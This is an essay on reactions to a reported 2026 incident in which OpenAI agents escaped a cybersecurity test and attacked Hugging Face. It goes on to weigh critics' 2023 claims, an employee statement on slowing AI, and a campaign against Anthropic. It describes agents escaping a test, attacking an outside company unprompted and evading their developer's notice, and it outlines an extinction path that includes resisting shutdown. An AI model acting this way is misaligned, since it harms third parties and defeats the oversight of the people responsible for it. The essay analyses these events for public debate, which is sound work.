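AI ethics scholars did not deny that the incident had happened. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quoted a post in which Timnit Gebru called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She thought it played down what the company had done. She wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison, but the press was talking about "rogue" models instead. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity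 test* that basic engineering could have prevented the incident. In her view, talk of machines with their own intentions excused OpenAI and made its models look unstoppable.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made almost the same criticism. He told Combs that if a chemical leaked from its container into a town, people would demand accountability from the company rather than marvel at how potent the chemical was. Bender had criticised the institute in 2023 for writing about "AI-caused harm" as if no company were involved, but Chaudhry was holding the company responsible.

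Khlaaf makes a good argument about blame. However, poor engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company without being told to. Gebru's description of "someone using bots to exploit security vulnerabilities" leaves this out. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that companies are responsible for their models but do not fully control them. He dismissed the theory that the attack was a marketing stunt, because OpenAI did not notice it for days and law enforcement had become involved. He acknowledged that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit outweighed the damage.

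### From one incident to extinction

Even the industry critic Gary Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people "aren't wrong to be concerned". The incident is good evidence that agents can escape a test, act against outsiders without instructions and cooperate in large numbers while their developer fails to notice, all of which were still predictions in 2023.

To cause human extinction, the agents would also have to survive discovery, get their own computers, resist every attempt to shut them down and acquire some means of killing people everywhere. In July they were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model.

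Some campaigners conflate the two dangers. The campaign page *Do not accept* opens by citing the attack as proof that AI systems are "already escaping our control", and later says that AI "will very likely kill everyone". Its support for the second claim includes an analogy with humanity's rise over other species, a survey of researchers and the extinction statement, none of which depends on the attack.

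Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is likely, wanted signatories of public statements to make clear which dangers they meant. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he complained that the phrase "emerging risks" can mean either models that break out and hack other companies or future machines that copy themselves, build their own factories and crowd humanity out.

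In 2023, Nello Cristianini asked for a specific path from AI to extinction. The attack makes the early part of one path less speculative, but the later part is as speculative as before. It should raise concern more among people who had thought it far-fetched that an AI system would escape and attack someone than among those who had always expected escapes.

The attack is also an awkward case for the argument by Seth Lazar and his co-authors that negligent or malicious people could do anything a rogue machine could, and probably sooner, because although OpenAI's staff were careless, the agents chose the target. Their preferred remedy, closer supervision of whoever holds the technology, would still have been the right one.

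### What critics said AI could not do

Several claims that critics made about AI systems in 2023 can now be compared with events.

| Claim in 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are not competitive with people (Gebru) | Mozilla judged Mythos as good as elite security researchers | Overtaken for hacking and much programming |
| OpenAI can control a model by not offering it to the public (Bender) | An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Overtaken |
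| Loss of control is speculative, and security flaws are the real danger (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Agents escaped a test and attacked a company | Overtaken for single incidents, but not for humanity losing control |
| Runaway AI is some way off (Lazar and co-authors) | The agents escaped, but people stopped them | Partly overtaken |
| Nobody is making a digital mind (Bender) | No test would settle it | Open |

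The failure of Bender's claim about control matters most for policy. OpenAI said the more capable of the two models in the attack "was never intended for public release", so rules that apply only when a company puts a product on the market would not have covered that model.

Another common claim was that language models only imitate ability. *Bounty available AI ethicists what are your object level*, a LessWrong post, lists objections to the pause letter, including that models mimic intelligence "without possessing the underlying content or abilities". The claim about abilities is now false for hacking, because a program that breaks into a company's servers has the ability to do so. Gebru was still arguing in *The Guardian* in May 2026 that models lack the content, or understanding. Tafani excerpts her article in *when you talk about these systems as conscious*. Gebru may be right, but a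 model that steals a company's data harms the company whether or not it understands anything.

In *Correcting the Record* (Bender, 2024), Bender complained that the BBC had made her seem to concede that "more sophisticated AI" might one day help with recipes. She rejected what she called constant appeals to a future with better versions of these systems. Ignoring such appeals is sensible when deciding whether to buy a product today, but it was a poor guide to the future, since much better versions arrived within two years.

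In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, Bender and Hanna wrote that chatbots "cannot perform the range of functions they purportedly fulfill". This claim is too broad to test as a whole, because companies have advertised chatbots for many purposes and it could be true of some and false of others.

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, also defended the sceptical case in 2026, arguing that fears of lost jobs and of extinction are equally speculative. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he wrote that language models only predict text, that agents are just these models linked together or connected to other software, and that AI has not measurably raised productivity. He cited a 2025 study in which AI tools made programmers 19% slower.

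Scherer describes how agents are built fairly well, but systems built this way attacked Hugging Face. His evidence on programming is also out of date. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, Axios reported. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models had done a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. Scherer's main fear, a stock market crash, does not depend on this part of his case, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works.

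### True warnings and profitable ones

The charge that companies exaggerate their systems' abilities has become much weaker for hacking and programming. Critics can still argue just as strongly that companies profit from their warnings, because an accurate warning can also advertise a product.

Gebru made the charge about profit in *The Guardian*, saying that talk of all-powerful machines helps keep money coming in and that Anthropic "brands itself as a benevolent AI 'safety' company". Investors were not deterred. Six months later, on 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

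The sale does not show that the warnings raised the price. A simpler explanation is that investors bought because Anthropic's models were good. Warnings have also cost the companies money, and a company that wanted only publicity could have got it for less. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training.

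Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, researchers could examine how the price moves after a warning. It would be hard to isolate the warning's effect, because companies often announce a danger and a new product together, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The profit argument is stronger when it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Bender's complaint about "unsubstantiated claims of power" weakens each time someone substantiates such a claim, but Khlaaf's complaint about OpenAI would be just as strong if the company's models were the best in the world at hacking.

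### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

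Dario Amodei signed, along with several of Anthropic's co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to one count that Mowshowitz reprints, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In a copy of the list from the day of publication, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 entries, almost a quarter, are anonymous.

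Critics in 2023 had feared that academics would lend company chiefs credibility by signing beside them. "Pacing the Frontier" was a statement by employees, so outside scholars did not face that choice. But Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, so it was not simply a revolt by worried staff.

Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He added that people who accuse the signatories of seeking regulatory capture or advertising their products may be afraid to believe that things are so serious. The anonymous signatures support his view, since people who want publicity do not usually hide their names, but sincere employees can still ask for something that benefits their employers.

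The request might suit the companies. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the government's work on the new tools, so the companies would help design the system that governs them. Limiting how fast the leading companies move could also protect their lead. But the signatories asked for international tools, and verifying a slowdown would require letting outsiders see what the companies were doing. Whether the system led to regulatory capture would depend on who ran it, which the statement leaves open.

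The text is vague for the same reason as the extinction statement. Mowshowitz, who admired the text, thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise because it let people sign without agreeing about the danger. Soares criticized the text clause by clause, much as Bender had done with the pause letter. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumes that AI is good and needs only a little care. Bender would presumably dislike the phrase too, though she would object to the claim that AI has such potential.

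### The Center for AI Safety turns on a former signatory

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety put Amodei's name near the top of its extinction statement. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center led a campaign against his company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center called Anthropic's behaviour a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI and consolidate power.

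Much of this is the credibility objection, now made by the people it was aimed at. Laurence Tribe and Bill McKibben, who had signed the extinction statement, also signed this one. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November.

The Center did not go as far as its old critics. It singled out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in the same race and their chiefs had also signed the 2023 extinction statement. The Center did not say the statement had been a mistake.

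Some signatories of the new list also have conflicts of interest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Not a safe AI company* that they included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI and now runs another AI company, also signed. Anthropic's competitors for customers, staff or investment could gain if people trusted Anthropic less, so an academic who signed might lend credibility to its rivals.

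At least one prominent figure in AI ethics accepted that. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's work on the ethics of machine learning and now runs Humane Intelligence, is among the first names on the list. The wording made it easier for a sceptic to sign because it attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic. Signatories can condemn the company's conduct without agreeing that such AI is possible, though they do have to accept that Anthropic is trying to build it.

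Other AI ethics scholars seem to have said little about either statement by early December. The episode notes for Bender and Hanna's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* list no discussion of "Pacing the Frontier". Their 3 August episode did address the "cyber incident" (the quotation marks are theirs) and Altman's claim that the world had already entered the "Singularity", a supposed point at which AI progress outpaces human understanding. On 16 November, two days before the Center's campaign against Anthropic, they criticised leading Democrats for drawing closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" campaigners, whom they called grifters.
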